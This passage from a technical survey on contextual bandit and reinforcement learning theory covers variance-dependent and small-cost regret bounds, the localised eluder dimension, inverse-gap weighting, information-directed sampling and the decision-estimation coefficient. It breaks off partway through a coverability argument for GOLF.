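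With $d$ for the eluder dimension and $L_T = \log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, the number of rounds with width above τ is then at most

$$3d\left(\frac{64L_T}{\tau}+\frac{64\sigma^2L_T}{\tau^2}+1\right).$$

Only the part of the new count proportional to the variance grows like $1/\tau^2$, whereas in the original lemma the whole count does. For σ = 0.01, 1,024 functions and $T = 10^8$, the new count allows about 6 million rounds per unit of $d$ with width above 0.001, compared with 79 million before. For widths above 0.1, the new count is worse because its constants are larger, allowing about 54,000 rounds per unit of $d$ compared with 7,900.

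Sorting the widths by size, as in the earlier regret proof, shows that the $k$-th largest is at most of order $dL_T/k + \sigma\sqrt{dL_T/k}$. Summing over $k$ gives a regret of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{d\,T\,L_T} + d\,L_T\log T .$$

The learner can estimate an unknown variance from the residuals of its own fit. Pacchiano proves that the summed squared residuals match the summed variances up to a factor of 2 and an additive term of order $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. If the variance is the same in every round, not knowing it only introduces an extra logarithm in the second term.

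If the variance changes from round to round and the learner does not know it, the bound has an extra factor $\sqrt d$. Write $\Lambda = \sum_t\sigma_t^2$ for the total variance. Jia and colleagues and Pacchiano both prove a regret of order

$$d\sqrt{\Lambda\log|\mathcal F|} + d\log|\mathcal F|$$

up to logarithms in $T$. The loss comes from the step that bounds the noise in a group of rounds with widths between τ and 2τ. The proof replaces every error in the group by the largest possible one, so the squared radius is of order $\tau\sqrt{\Lambda\log|\mathcal F|}$. Up to $d/\tau^2$ times this many rounds can be that wide, and multiplying by the width τ leaves $d\sqrt{\Lambda\log|\mathcal F|}$. In the 2025 version of the paper, Pacchiano expects that a sharper analysis of the same algorithm might replace $d$ by $\sqrt d$.

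### A price that remains without noise

Worst-case regret bounds for contextual bandits with few actions do not require a small eluder dimension. SquareCB (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) has regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal F|}$ for $A$ actions and any class $\mathcal F$. Jia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee the analogous variance-dependent bound, of order $\sqrt{A\Lambda\log|\mathcal F|}+A\log|\mathcal F|$, for every class, where $\Lambda$ is the total variance.

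Their hard case has no noise. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every context. Every other action gives 0, except for one action that gives 1 in a single context. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely contexts, one risky action and ten million rounds. The learner loses 1/2 whenever it tries the risky action in a wrong context, and on average it tries about 500 contexts before it finds the right one, so it loses about 250 in total. If it never tries the risky action, it loses 1/2 on each of about 10,000 visits to the right context, or 5,000 in total. With Λ = 0, the hoped-for bound would be of order $A\log|\mathcal F| \approx 14$. The eluder dimension of the class is 999.

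In general, they show that for any $A$ and $d$ there is a problem on which every algorithm has a regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{\min\{A,d\}\,\Lambda} + \min\{d,\sqrt{AT}\}.$$

One interpretation is that the learner has to search the whole class for functions close to the truth, and then estimate rewards precisely among those functions. Less noise makes the estimation easier but does not help with the search. When the variance is constant, the regret from estimation hides the regret from the search.

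The algorithm VarCB nearly matches this bound if the learner knows each round's variance before it acts. VarCB considers only actions that some function in the confidence set ranks best. If the functions still disagree noticeably about one of these actions, the learner plays the one with the largest uncertainty $g$. Each such play loses at most twice the largest width among the remaining actions, and together these plays add about $d\log|\mathcal F|$ to the regret. In every other round the functions nearly agree, and the learner follows SquareCB's rule, which plays actions with worse predicted rewards less often. These rounds add $\sqrt{A\Lambda\log|\mathcal F|}$ to the regret. To handle changing variances, the learner runs a separate copy of VarCB for each range of variances.

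If an adversary can choose the variance after seeing the learner's action, the loss can be of order $\sqrt{d\Lambda}$ even with two actions. Suppose the risky action is now better or worse than the safe one by only a small amount ε, and the adversary adds noise only when the learner takes it. The learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy trials in each of $d$ contexts and loses ε in most of them, so it loses about $d/\varepsilon$. The total variance Λ is only of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, so this loss is of order $\sqrt{d\Lambda}$.

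A learner can achieve lower regret if its class specifies the whole distribution of each reward, not just its mean. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a learner can achieve regret $\sqrt{d\Lambda\log|\mathcal M|}+d\log|\mathcal M|$ for a class $\mathcal M$ of these models, without being told the variances. Jia and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved in general, even when $A$ is much smaller than $d$.

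### Lower bounds for linear problems

For a linear contextual bandit with $p$ features, the general lower bound on regret is only $\sqrt{p\Lambda}$, while the SAVE algorithm (Zhao and others, 2023) achieves $p\sqrt\Lambda + p$ up to logarithms. *Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits* (He and Gu, 2025) proves a lower bound that matches SAVE's upper bound up to logarithms. For any sequence of variances fixed in advance whose total $\Lambda$ is at least $1+384p^2$, some problem forces regret of at least order $p\sqrt\Lambda/\log T$, even if the learner knows the whole sequence from the start.

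When all rounds have variance $\sigma^2$, the lower-bound construction uses actions with coordinates ±1 and a hidden vector whose coordinates are $\pm1/\sqrt{96T}$. The learner can barely detect the sign of each coordinate in $T$ rounds, and its average regret is at least $p\,\sigma\sqrt T/(8\sqrt6)$, where $p$ is the number of features. For ten features, σ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 26. When the variance changes between rounds, the construction groups rounds of similar variance and gives each group its own coordinates and actions, so that low-noise rounds provide no information about the parameters that determine rewards in high-noise rounds.

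This separation requires the set of available actions to change between rounds. If the set is fixed and the first $p$ rounds have no noise, the learner can try $p$ linearly independent actions and learn every reward exactly, however noisy the later rounds are. If the set changes, someone who wants to help the learner and can choose each round's variance after seeing the available actions can remove the noise whenever a new direction appears. This keeps the regret of order $p$, even if the total variance is proportional to $T$. He and Gu conclude that no lower bound in terms of Λ can hold for all variance sequences chosen after the available actions are known.

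The table compares the bounds when $d \le \sqrt{AT}$, omitting logarithms of $T$. Its first row combines upper bounds by Jia and colleagues and by Pacchiano.

| Problem | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| General class, learner sees the variance before acting | $\sqrt{\min\{A,d\}\Lambda\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert}+d\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert$ | $\sqrt{\min\{A,d\}\Lambda}+d$ |
| General class, variance may depend on the action | $d\sqrt{\Lambda\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert}+d\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert$ | $\sqrt{d\Lambda}+d$ |
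| Linear, $p$ features | $p\sqrt\Lambda+p$ | $p\sqrt\Lambda$ |

For a linear class, $\log|\mathcal F|$ and $d$ are both of order $p$, so the general upper bound gives $p^{3/2}\sqrt\Lambda$. The improvement Pacchiano expects would reduce it to $p\sqrt\Lambda$.

### Why squared loss misses small costs

Suppose the learner observes costs between 0 and 1 and tries to keep them low, and let $\eta^*$ be the average cost of the best action. A small-cost bound replaces the leading term $\sqrt T$ with $\sqrt{T\eta^*}$. Any cost $Y$ in this range satisfies $Y^2\le Y$, so its variance is at most its mean, and an action with a low average cost also has low variance.

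The unweighted least-squares fit does not exploit this, even if the learner sees the cost of every action. Suppose the learner has data from a million rounds and must choose between two functions, $f^*$ and $g$. In the common context, action A never costs anything and action B costs 1 with probability 0.0005, but $g$ swaps the two means. In a rare context, which comes up 100 times, both actions have the same cost, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $g$ predicts 0.55 instead of 0.5. If at least 56 of the 100 rare rounds cost 1, which happens in about 14% of runs, $g$ has the smaller squared loss.

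A learner that trusts $g$ plays B in the common context and incurs about 500 more cost per million rounds than the best policy, whose total cost is about 50. The data contain about 500 costs from action B that $g$ does not predict, but squared loss penalizes $g$ by only 0.25 for missing them. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, prove a general version with two contexts, two actions and two functions. For every sample size $n$ above $10^8$, there is a problem where the best policy has an average cost of at most $128/n$ but, with probability at least 10%, the least-squares policy's average cost is at least $1/(32\sqrt n)$ higher. At a billion samples, this extra cost is at least 7.7 times the optimal cost. Least squares depends on the largest noise in any context, but a small-cost bound requires dependence on the average noise.

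### Sets built from log loss

The remedy is to score predictions with the log loss,

$$\ell(y,q) = y\log\frac1q + (1-y)\log\frac1{1-q},$$

which is very large when a cost appears that $q$ called nearly impossible. The distance that matters is the triangular discrimination, $\Delta(p,q) = (p-q)^2/(p+q)$. For means of 0.0005 and 0 it equals 0.0005, while the squared difference is 0.00000025. For 0.5 and 0.55 the two are almost the same.

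For an optimistic learner, the link to regret takes a few lines. The chosen function $f_t$ promises a cost of at most $\eta^*$ at the chosen action $a_t$. If the real cost there is $\eta^*+r$, then $r \le f^*(a_t)-f_t(a_t)$, and the two values add up to at most $2\eta^*+r$. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the discrimination between them,

$$r^2 \le (2\eta^*+r)\,\Delta_t, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad r \le \sqrt{2\eta^*\Delta_t} + \Delta_t .$$

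Summing over rounds and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \sqrt{2T\eta^*\sum_t\Delta_t} + \sum_t\Delta_t .$$

A log-loss confidence set keeps every function whose summed log loss is within a margin β of the smallest. For costs of 0 and 1, the exponential of a difference in log loss is a likelihood ratio, so the gambler argument gives β = $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ for a finite class. The same margin works for any costs between 0 and 1, because the ratio at an intermediate cost is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at 0 and 1. Applying the argument to the square root of the ratio shows that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every function in the set has a summed discrimination from $f^*$ of at most $6\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. With 1,024 functions and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 60. A function that predicts 0 for an action with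 mean cost 0.0005 can then stay in the set for at most about 120,000 plays of that action, whereas it could stay in a least-squares set with squared radius 19.9 for about 80 million.

With few actions, the learner can avoid the eluder dimension altogether. FastCB, the algorithm of Foster and Krishnamurthy, combines log-loss regression with a version of SquareCB's rule that explores less when predicted costs are low. If the best policy's total cost is $L^*$, its expected regret is at most

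$$40\sqrt{L^*A\log|\mathcal F|} + 600\,A\log|\mathcal F| .$$

In experiments on classification data sets, it usually beat SquareCB, and most of the gain came from changing the loss. The bound is consistent with the noiseless lower bound above. In that lower bound, the safe action costs 1/2 in nearly every context, so the best policy's total cost is about $T/2$ even though the variance is 0.

### Counting surprises in excess loss

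With many actions, or in reinforcement learning, the learner usually relies on optimism, and the analysis needs an eluder-type dimension again. The paper *Eluder dimension* uses the $\ell_1$ version, which adds up absolute values instead of squares. For a class Ψ of functions, a point $x$ is ε-independent of $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if some ψ in Ψ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n|\psi(x_i)| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\psi(x)|>\varepsilon .$$

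The rest of the definition is as before. Each candidate $f$ has a function $\psi_f$, where $\psi_f(a)$ is the expected excess log loss of $f$ over the true function $f^*$ at action $a$. With squared loss in place of log loss, $\psi_f(a)$ is $(f(a)-f^*(a))^2$, and the definition becomes the earlier variant with $f^*$ fixed, at the scale $\varepsilon^2$.

With high probability, the excess losses of the chosen function at past actions add up to at most 4β. By the sorting argument, at most about $(4\beta/\varepsilon+1)d$ rounds then have an excess loss above ε. The $k$-th largest excess loss is therefore at most about $4\beta d/k$, and the excess losses sum to at most about $4\beta d\log T$. Since the excess log loss is at least a constant times the discrimination, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\eta^*d\beta}+d\beta$ up to logarithms.

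However, $d$ may be large when $\eta^*$ is small. In a logistic bandit, the mean cost is $1/(1+e^{-u})$ with $u = \langle\theta^*,a\rangle$, where actions have length at most 1 and parameters have length at most $S$. The lowest possible cost is about $e^{-S}$, and the usual upper bounds on $d$ contain a factor of order $e^S$, like the factor $r^2$ for generalised linear models. If $d$ grows that fast, the product $\eta^*d$ does not shrink as $S$ grows, and the small-cost bound gives no improvement.

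### Localising the dimension

The solution in *Eluder dimension* is to treat large and small surprises separately. The localised dimension $\dim^\sigma(\varepsilon)$ considers only scales between ε and a threshold σ (not a noise level here). In rounds where the excess loss exceeds σ, the proof lets the learner lose the maximum of 1. Write $d_\sigma$ for $\dim^\sigma(1/T)$. With high probability, and for every σ at once,

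$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 3\sqrt{T\eta^*\,\Gamma_\sigma} + 6\,\Gamma_\sigma + \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sigma}+1\right)\dim^\sigma(\sigma) + 1 ,$$

where $\Gamma_\sigma$ is of order $d_\sigma\beta\log T$. The learner never has to choose σ, which appears only in the proof. An earlier version of the paper contained a serious error, which Marc Abeille pointed out, and the corrected proof localises by scale in this way.

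In the logistic bandit, the proof needs to consider only functions near the truth when the scale ω is small. The excess loss is a convex function of the parameter, with its minimum of 0 at $\theta^*$. If a distant parameter makes a point independent at scale ω, we can move that parameter towards $\theta^*$ until its excess loss at the point is exactly ω, and this does not increase its excess losses at the earlier points. When $\omega \le 1/(12e^S)$, the value of $u$ under the moved parameter differs from its value under $\theta^*$ by at most 1 at every point of the sequence. The slope of the logistic function then varies by a factor of at most $e$, so the determinant proof for linear classes applies with no factor $e^S$.

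With $p$ features, the localised dimension is of order $p\log(ST)$ and β is of order $Sp\log(ST)$. The leading term of the regret is therefore about $p\sqrt{S\,T\eta^*}$, and a factor of order $e^S$ appears only in a term that does not multiply $\sqrt T$. That term is very large with the paper's constants. For ten features and $S=7$, which allows a cost of about one in a thousand, β is about 240,000 after a million rounds, and $4\beta/\sigma$ is about 13 billion. The proof therefore gives no information about runs shorter than about 13 billion rounds.

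### How large the global dimension must be

To show that localising is necessary, *Eluder dimension* proves a lower bound on the global dimension. For the logistic bandit, with $b = \min\{\lfloor S\rfloor, p-1\}$ and $S\ge4$, the corollary states that the dimension can be at least

$$\frac{p-1}{4b}\,e^{b/4300}$$

at every scale up to 1/8. This exceeds the number of features only when $S$ is above about 53,000. The constant 4,300 comes from the smallest case, $S=4$, and the theorem behind the corollary is stronger, with an exponent that approaches $S/40$ as $S$ grows. But even the theorem exceeds the number of features only from about $S=290$, where the best cost in the construction is about $10^{-63}$. For $S=7$ and ten features it gives 0.33, which is no constraint at all.

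The theorem does not prove the paper's claim that the dimension grows like $e^S$ and so cancels the small cost. The best cost in the theorem's construction is about $e^{-S/2}$, and a dimension of $e^{S/40}$ preserves almost all of the gain from that small cost.

The same construction gives a much larger eluder dimension when there are many features. It uses unit vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, with one action for each. The true parameter gives $u=-S/2$ at every action, and the $i$-th alternative gives $u=0$ at action $i$ and $-\frac S2+\frac S2\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ at every other action $j$. The published proof draws the vectors from a space of at most $S$ dimensions. With $S^3$ dimensions, its packing lemma provides about $e^{S/2}/6$ vectors whose inner products are at most $2/S$ in absolute value. Each alternative then changes $u$ by at most 1 at the other actions, so its excess loss is at most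 $0.72\,e^{-S/2}$ at each of them and less than 1/8 in total. Its excess loss at its own action is above 1/8. The actions are therefore all independent, and the eluder dimension is at least about $e^{S/2}/6$. The product of this dimension and the best cost does not shrink as $S$ grows.

So the global dimension can cancel the benefit of a small optimal cost, at least with about $S^3$ features. For $S=30$, that is 27,000 features and a dimension of more than 500,000. Neither calculation shows whether localising is necessary for problems with only a few features. Both concern the dimension, not the regret of any algorithm, and the localised upper bound holds either way.

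### Small costs in Markov decision processes

In a logistic bandit, the learner can also localise with a warm-up phase that explores until all remaining parameters are close to the truth. In a Markov decision process, the learner cannot visit any state at will, so localising only in the proof is more useful. The paper's algorithm, ℓ-GOLF, is GOLF with costs instead of rewards and a general loss, such as log loss, instead of squared loss.

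Completeness works as before, but the one-step errors are now measured by the discrimination and must add up along an episode. The discrimination equals $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ up to a factor of 2. Adding the same immediate cost to $p$ and $q$ brings their square roots closer together, and averaging over next states does not increase the expected squared gap. The square root of the discrimination between the predicted and the real cost of an episode is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the sum of the corresponding one-step errors.

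If an episode's total cost is at most 1 and the best policy's average cost is $v^*$, the leading term of the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{d_\sigma\,\beta\,T\,v^*}$$

up to logarithms, where $d_\sigma$ is the largest localised dimension of any step. This is GOLF's bound with $T$ replaced by $Tv^*$. The dimension applies to excess losses averaged over the states and actions that a policy visits, as in the Bellman eluder dimension. The logistic calculation above covers only single actions, and an average of logistic functions is not itself logistic. Whether the localised dimension stays free of the factor $e^S$ for such averages needs a separate argument.

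## Where the eluder dimension overstates the difficulty

An optimistic learner has low regret when the eluder dimension is small, but learning does not require this. For some classes with a very large eluder dimension, a different algorithm has low regret, and for others an optimistic learner does far better than its regret bound.

### A million contexts and two actions

Foster and Rakhlin give a contextual bandit in which an optimistic algorithm explores far too much. There are $N$ contexts, two actions and no noise. Under the true function $f^*$, the first action has reward 1/2 and the second has reward 0 in every context. For each context $i$, the class also contains a function $f_i$ that agrees with $f^*$ except in context $i$, where the first action has reward 0 and the second has reward 1.

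Until the learner has seen context $i$, $f_i$ fits the data perfectly. The optimistic learner therefore tries the second action in every new context and loses 1/2 each time. If a million contexts appear once each, it loses 500,000 in a million rounds, the most it could lose. The eluder dimension of the class is at least $N$, so the regret bound for optimism correctly allows for a loss this large.

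But exploring is pointless here. Learning that the second action is bad in context $i$ doesn't help if context $i$ never returns, and the second action could be better in at most one context in a million. A learner that mostly follows its predictions would lose very little.

### Inverse-gap weighting

SquareCB, which came up in the previous section, is such a learner. In each round it takes an estimate $\hat f$ of the reward function, finds the action $\hat a$ with the highest predicted reward in the current context, and plays action $a$ with probability

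$$p(a) = \frac{1}{c + 2\gamma\left(\hat f(\hat a) - \hat f(a)\right)} .$$

The number $c$, between 1 and the number of actions $A$, is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger γ means less exploration. With γ = 50 and predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the probabilities are about 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. This rule is called inverse-gap weighting.

Its main property is that, for any estimate and any true function,

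$$f^*(a^*) - \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[f^*(a)\right] \le \frac A\gamma + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[\left(\hat f(a)-f^*(a)\right)^2\right].$$

To prove this, we split the loss on the left into the cost of exploring if the estimate were right, the amount by which the estimate overrates the actions played, and the amount by which it underrates the best action:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[\hat f(\hat a) - \hat f(a)\right] + \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[\hat f(a) - f^*(a)\right] + \left(f^*(a^*) - \hat f(\hat a)\right).$$

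- The exploration cost is at most $(A-1)/(2\gamma)$, because the rule makes each action's probability times its predicted gap at most $1/(2\gamma)$.
- The overrating is at most $\frac1{2\gamma} + \frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[(\hat f-f^*)^2]$, since $z \le \frac1{2\gamma}+\frac\gamma2z^2$ for every number $z$.
- The underrating equals $f^*(a^*)-\hat f(a^*)$ minus the predicted gap $g = \hat f(\hat a)-\hat f(a^*)$. The same kind of inequality, weighted by $p(a^*)$, bounds it by $\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[(\hat f-f^*)^2] + \frac1{2\gamma p(a^*)} - g$. Since $1/p(a^*) = c+2\gamma g$, the last two terms add up to $c/(2\gamma)$, which is at most $A/(2\gamma)$.

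The cancellation in the last step explains the formula. The learner has little data on an action it rarely plays, so its estimate for that action may be far too low. But it plays an action rarely only when the predicted gap is large, and that gap exactly offsets the extra regret the missing data could cause.

Summing over $T$ rounds bounds the regret by $AT/\gamma$ plus γ times the total squared error of the estimates. The estimates are the average predictions of the weighted forecaster used earlier to derive a confidence radius. For rewards between 0 and 1, its total squared error at the points the learner plays is on average at most $2\log|\mathcal F|$, whatever the order of the contexts. The best γ then gives an expected regret of at most

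$$2\sqrt{2AT\log|\mathcal F|} .$$

In the example this is about 15,000, compared with 500,000 for optimism.

The eluder dimension does not appear in SquareCB's regret bound because the bound on the forecaster's error already covers each new point. A least-squares confidence set limits errors only at past points, so its analysis uses the eluder dimension to extend that limit to the next point. SquareCB's bound instead grows with the number of actions $A$, so it is useful only when $A$ is small. When contexts are independent draws from one distribution, ordinary least squares can replace the forecaster. Simchi-Levi and Xu proved this for a version that refits only when the amount of data has doubled.

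### Plain policy optimisation

When contexts are drawn from one distribution, an even simpler rule works. Attias and colleagues analyse policy optimisation without an exploration bonus. The learner starts by choosing actions uniformly at random. After each round it fits a loss function $\hat f_t$ to all its data by least squares, multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta\hat f_t(x,a)}$, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With high probability, the regret is of order $\sqrt{AT\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}$ up to logarithmic factors.

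The learner explores only because the learning rate η is small, so even an action that looks bad loses probability slowly. For two actions, a million rounds, 1,024 functions and δ = 0.05, the theorem sets η to about 0.00017. If one action's fitted loss is always 0.5 above the other's, the odds of choosing it shrink by a factor of $e$ only about every 11,500 rounds.

The proof considers one context at a time. Suppose that an action's true loss there is Δ above the best. Unless the fits are very inaccurate, both actions keep a probability of order $1/A$ for the first $1/(\eta\Delta)$ rounds or so. These early rounds stay in the data for good, so later fits cannot be badly wrong about either action without a large squared error. After about $\log(AT)/(\eta\Delta)$ rounds, the worse action can therefore keep a probability above $1/(AT)$ only if the cumulative squared error $S$ at this context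 is at least of order $\Delta/(A\eta)$. The regret at the context is then at most of order

$$A\eta T S + \frac{\log^2(AT)}{\eta} .$$

The first term covers gaps too small to detect from the fits, and the second covers the early rounds. Averaged over contexts, $S$ is of order $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)\log T$. Choosing η to balance the two terms then gives the theorem.

### Two problems with the same eluder dimension

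When there are very many actions, a factor of $A$ makes these bounds useless, and the learner has to exploit the structure of the class across actions. The eluder dimension is one measure of that structure, but it depends only on the differences between functions. It therefore stays the same if every reward function $f$ is replaced by $1-f$, even though this replacement can turn a hopeless problem into an easy one.

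The ReLU unit with a bias, $\max(\langle w,x\rangle+b,\,0)$, has an eluder dimension that is exponential in the number of dimensions. When this unit is the reward, every algorithm does need exponentially many samples to find the best action, as Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) prove in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. The ten-dimensional functions used earlier for the eluder dimension at scale 0.01 show why. Each is zero outside a cap that covers at most one part in 3.9 million of the sphere. If the cap is placed at random, a learner receives only zeros until it hits the cap, and it needs about two million plays for an even chance of hitting it.

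If the reward is instead $1-\max(\langle w,x\rangle+b,\,0)$, it is concave in the action. For such classes, Foster and Rakhlin report a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the dimension. The reward is now at its maximum on the flat region, so a learner that gets no information there also incurs no regret.

Without noise, even an optimistic learner solves this version quickly. Whenever it loses reward, it is on the sloping part, so the reward reveals $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ exactly, and every function still in the confidence set has this value at that action. If the features $(x,1)$ of a new action were a linear combination of those from earlier rounds in which the learner lost reward, the optimistic prediction for that action would be exact, and the learner would lose nothing by choosing it. The learner therefore loses reward in at most $d+1$ rounds when actions are $d$-dimensional,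 which is eleven rounds in the example.

The eluder dimension does not capture this because it counts disagreements in both directions. In the long ReLU sequence, the true reward after the flip is 1 everywhere, and each alternative function predicts less than 1 at one point. A low predicted value gives an optimistic learner no reason to play an action.

Optimism can also fail when the true reward is very simple. Dong and colleagues consider a linear reward on the sphere and a class of two-layer neural networks that contains it. They prove that an optimistic algorithm needs exponentially many samples even with the tightest possible upper bound, because it keeps testing for narrow bumps that some network in the class allows, and each test rules out only a tiny part of the class. If one of those bumps were real, finding the global maximum would require finding the bump, which no algorithm could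 do quickly.

Their algorithm, ViOlin, aims only for a local maximum. It plays the action with the highest average predicted reward under its current models, and trains the models to predict the reward and also its slope and curvature at the previous action. Its regret relative to approximate local maxima typically grows like $T^{3/4}$ and depends on the complexity of the model class rather than the number of action dimensions. The guarantee assumes rewards without noise. They prove that with Gaussian noise, even a small class of linear functions can require a number of samples proportional to the dimension.

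### An action that optimism never plays

An optimistic learner never plays an action it knows is suboptimal, however much it could learn from it. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), also by Russo and Van Roy, gives a minimal example. Among actions 1 to $K$, action $\theta$ gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action 0 gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$. There is no noise, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $K$.

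A single play of action 0 reveals θ, so a learner that starts with it has total regret below 1. Optimism and posterior sampling never play action 0, because its reward is at most 1/2 and under every candidate function some other action has reward 1. They try the other actions one by one, and with $K=1{,}000$ their regret is about 500 on average. The eluder dimension is at least 999 with or without action 0. Adding an action can never lower it, because the longest sequence can leave the new action out.

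This example would fail with noise, because the rewards of action 0 for θ = 999 and θ = 1,000 differ by only 0.0000005. Foster and Rakhlin describe a version that works with noise. They add $\log_2A$ "cheating" actions to $A$ ordinary ones, and the $i$-th cheating action has mean reward equal to minus the $i$-th binary digit of the best action's number. With 1,024 ordinary actions, there are ten cheating actions, each with mean reward 0 or −1. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, playing each of them 43 times reveals all ten digits with probability at least 95%. This adds at most 860 to the regret, and the learner can then always play the best action. Optimism and posterior sampling never play the cheating actions, so their regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ in the worst case, or about 32,000 after a million rounds.

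Russo and Van Roy's remedy is information-directed sampling. In each round, the learner picks the distribution over actions that minimises the squared expected regret divided by the information gained about which action is best. The advantage over optimism and posterior sampling can be large even when no action looks useless. Suppose that one of 1,024 coefficients is 1 and the rest are 0, and that the learner picks any group of coefficients and receives their average as its reward. At the start, all actions have the same expected reward. Optimism and posterior sampling test one coefficient at a time, because only an action that picks a single coefficient can be optimal, and they may need about 1,000 rounds. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining coefficients in each round and finishes in ten rounds.

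### When the search is unavoidable

So far the goal has been regret of order $\sqrt T$, but one may instead want an instance-dependent bound, which is much lower when the problem is easy, for example because the best action is better than the others by a wide margin. According to Li and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Foster, Rakhlin, Simchi-Levi and Xu proves lower bounds in terms of the eluder dimension for contextual bandit algorithms that aim for instance-dependent bounds. The same paper introduced the variant of the eluder dimension that compares every function with a fixed $f^*$.

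The noiseless problem of Jia and colleagues in the previous section, with 1,000 contexts and ten million rounds, shows why the dependence arises. A learner that never tries the risky action loses about 5,000 in reward if that action has reward 1 in some context. To guarantee a much smaller loss, it has to try the action in nearly every context. Until the first success, it cannot tell whether the action is ever rewarded, so it makes the same search when the action never is, and loses nearly 500.

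That is worthwhile when contexts return this often, since $\sqrt{AT}$ is about 4,500. To beat the $\sqrt{AT}$ rate, a learner has to search every context, and the eluder dimension of the class, here 1,000, counts those searches. With a million contexts and a million rounds, the learner loses more reward by searching than it can gain from what it finds. The eluder dimension does not depend on the number of rounds, so a learner cannot use it alone to determine which of these situations it is in.

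### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and Rakhlin measure the difficulty of exploration by asking how well any rule could do what inverse-gap weighting does. Write $a_f$ for the best action under $f$. The decision-estimation coefficient of a class at an estimate $\hat f$ is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal F,\hat f) = \min_p\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[f(a_f)-f(a)-\gamma\left(f(a)-\hat f(a)\right)^2\right],$$

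where the minimum is over distributions on the actions. It is the regret of a round minus γ times the information that the round provides, for the best exploration rule against the worst function. The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$, is its largest value over all estimates that are averages of functions in the class.

An algorithm that plays the minimising distribution in every round has regret at most

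$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal F)\,T + \gamma\cdot(\text{total squared error of the estimates}),$$

by the same one-line argument as for SquareCB. For $A$ unrelated actions, inverse-gap weighting (with 2γ in place of γ) is exactly the minimiser, and the coefficient is $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$.

The coefficient accounts for the information from the cheating actions, which optimism misses. Suppose the estimate is a member of the class. The learner plays the estimate's best action with probability $1-q$ and a uniformly random cheating action with probability $q$. If the estimate's best action is truly the best, the expected regret is at most $2q$. Otherwise the indices of the two actions differ in at least one binary digit, so the expected squared error is at least $q/\log_2A$, and the value of the game is at most $2-\gamma q/\log_2A$. With $q = 2\log_2A/\gamma$, the coefficient is at most $4\log_2A/\gamma$.

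| Class | Coefficient, up to constants and logarithms | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ unrelated actions | $A/\gamma$ | $A$ |
| Linear functions of $p$ features | $p/\gamma$ | order $p$ |
| $A$ actions and $\log_2A$ cheating actions | $\log_2A/\gamma$ | at least $A$ |
| One minus a ReLU unit, $d$ dimensions | at most $d^4/\gamma$ | exponential in $d$ |

A small eluder dimension implies a small coefficient. Up to logarithms, the coefficient is at most $\varepsilon + d(\varepsilon)/\gamma$, where $d(\varepsilon)$ is the eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ of the class of differences between functions. The last two rows show that a small coefficient does not imply a small eluder dimension. Optimism is one strategy for the learner in this game. If the learner restricts the maximum to the functions in its current confidence set, then even at $\gamma = 0$ the optimistic action keeps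 the value at or below the width $w_t(a_t)$, which the eluder argument sums.

The coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, so Foster and Rakhlin describe it as characterising the best possible regret up to a factor for estimation, $\log|\mathcal F|$, which appears only in the upper bound. The coefficient is a worst case over the class, so it does not describe instance-dependent regret. The upper bound can also be loose in $T$. For the cheating actions, the general theorem gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\log_2A\cdot T\log|\mathcal F|}$, but reading off the digits incurs only a fixed regret. A refined version of the algorithm is needed to match this.

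### Coverability and GOLF

In a Markov decision process, the GOLF algorithm can have low regret for a reason that concerns the environment instead of the function class. Let $d^\pi(z)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ visits the state–action pair $z$ at a given step. The coverability coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which some distribution μ satisfies

$$d^\pi(z) \le C\,\mu(z) \qquad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every pair } z,$$

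taking the largest value over steps. The learner does not need to know μ. Li notes in the 2025 thesis that value-based methods can adapt to coverability, a result that goes back to Xie and others in 2022.

The argument replaces the sorting of points into groups by a count of visits. Let $d_t$ be the visiting probabilities of the policy in episode $t$, let $D_t(z)=\sum_{i<t}d_i(z)$, and let $e_t$ be the Bellman error of the candidate that GOLF chooses. Call a pair fresh while $D_t(z) < C\mu(z)$. The total probability of visiting $z$ while it is fresh is at most $2C\mu(z)$. Summed over all pairs this is $2C$, so fresh pairs add at most $2C$ to the sum of errors over the whole run. For all other pairs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

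$$\sum_{t,z} d_t(z)\,|e_t(z)| \le \sqrt{\sum_{t,z}\frac{d_t(z)^2}{D_t(z)}}\ \sqrt{\sum_{t,z}D_t(z)\,e_t(z)^2} .$$

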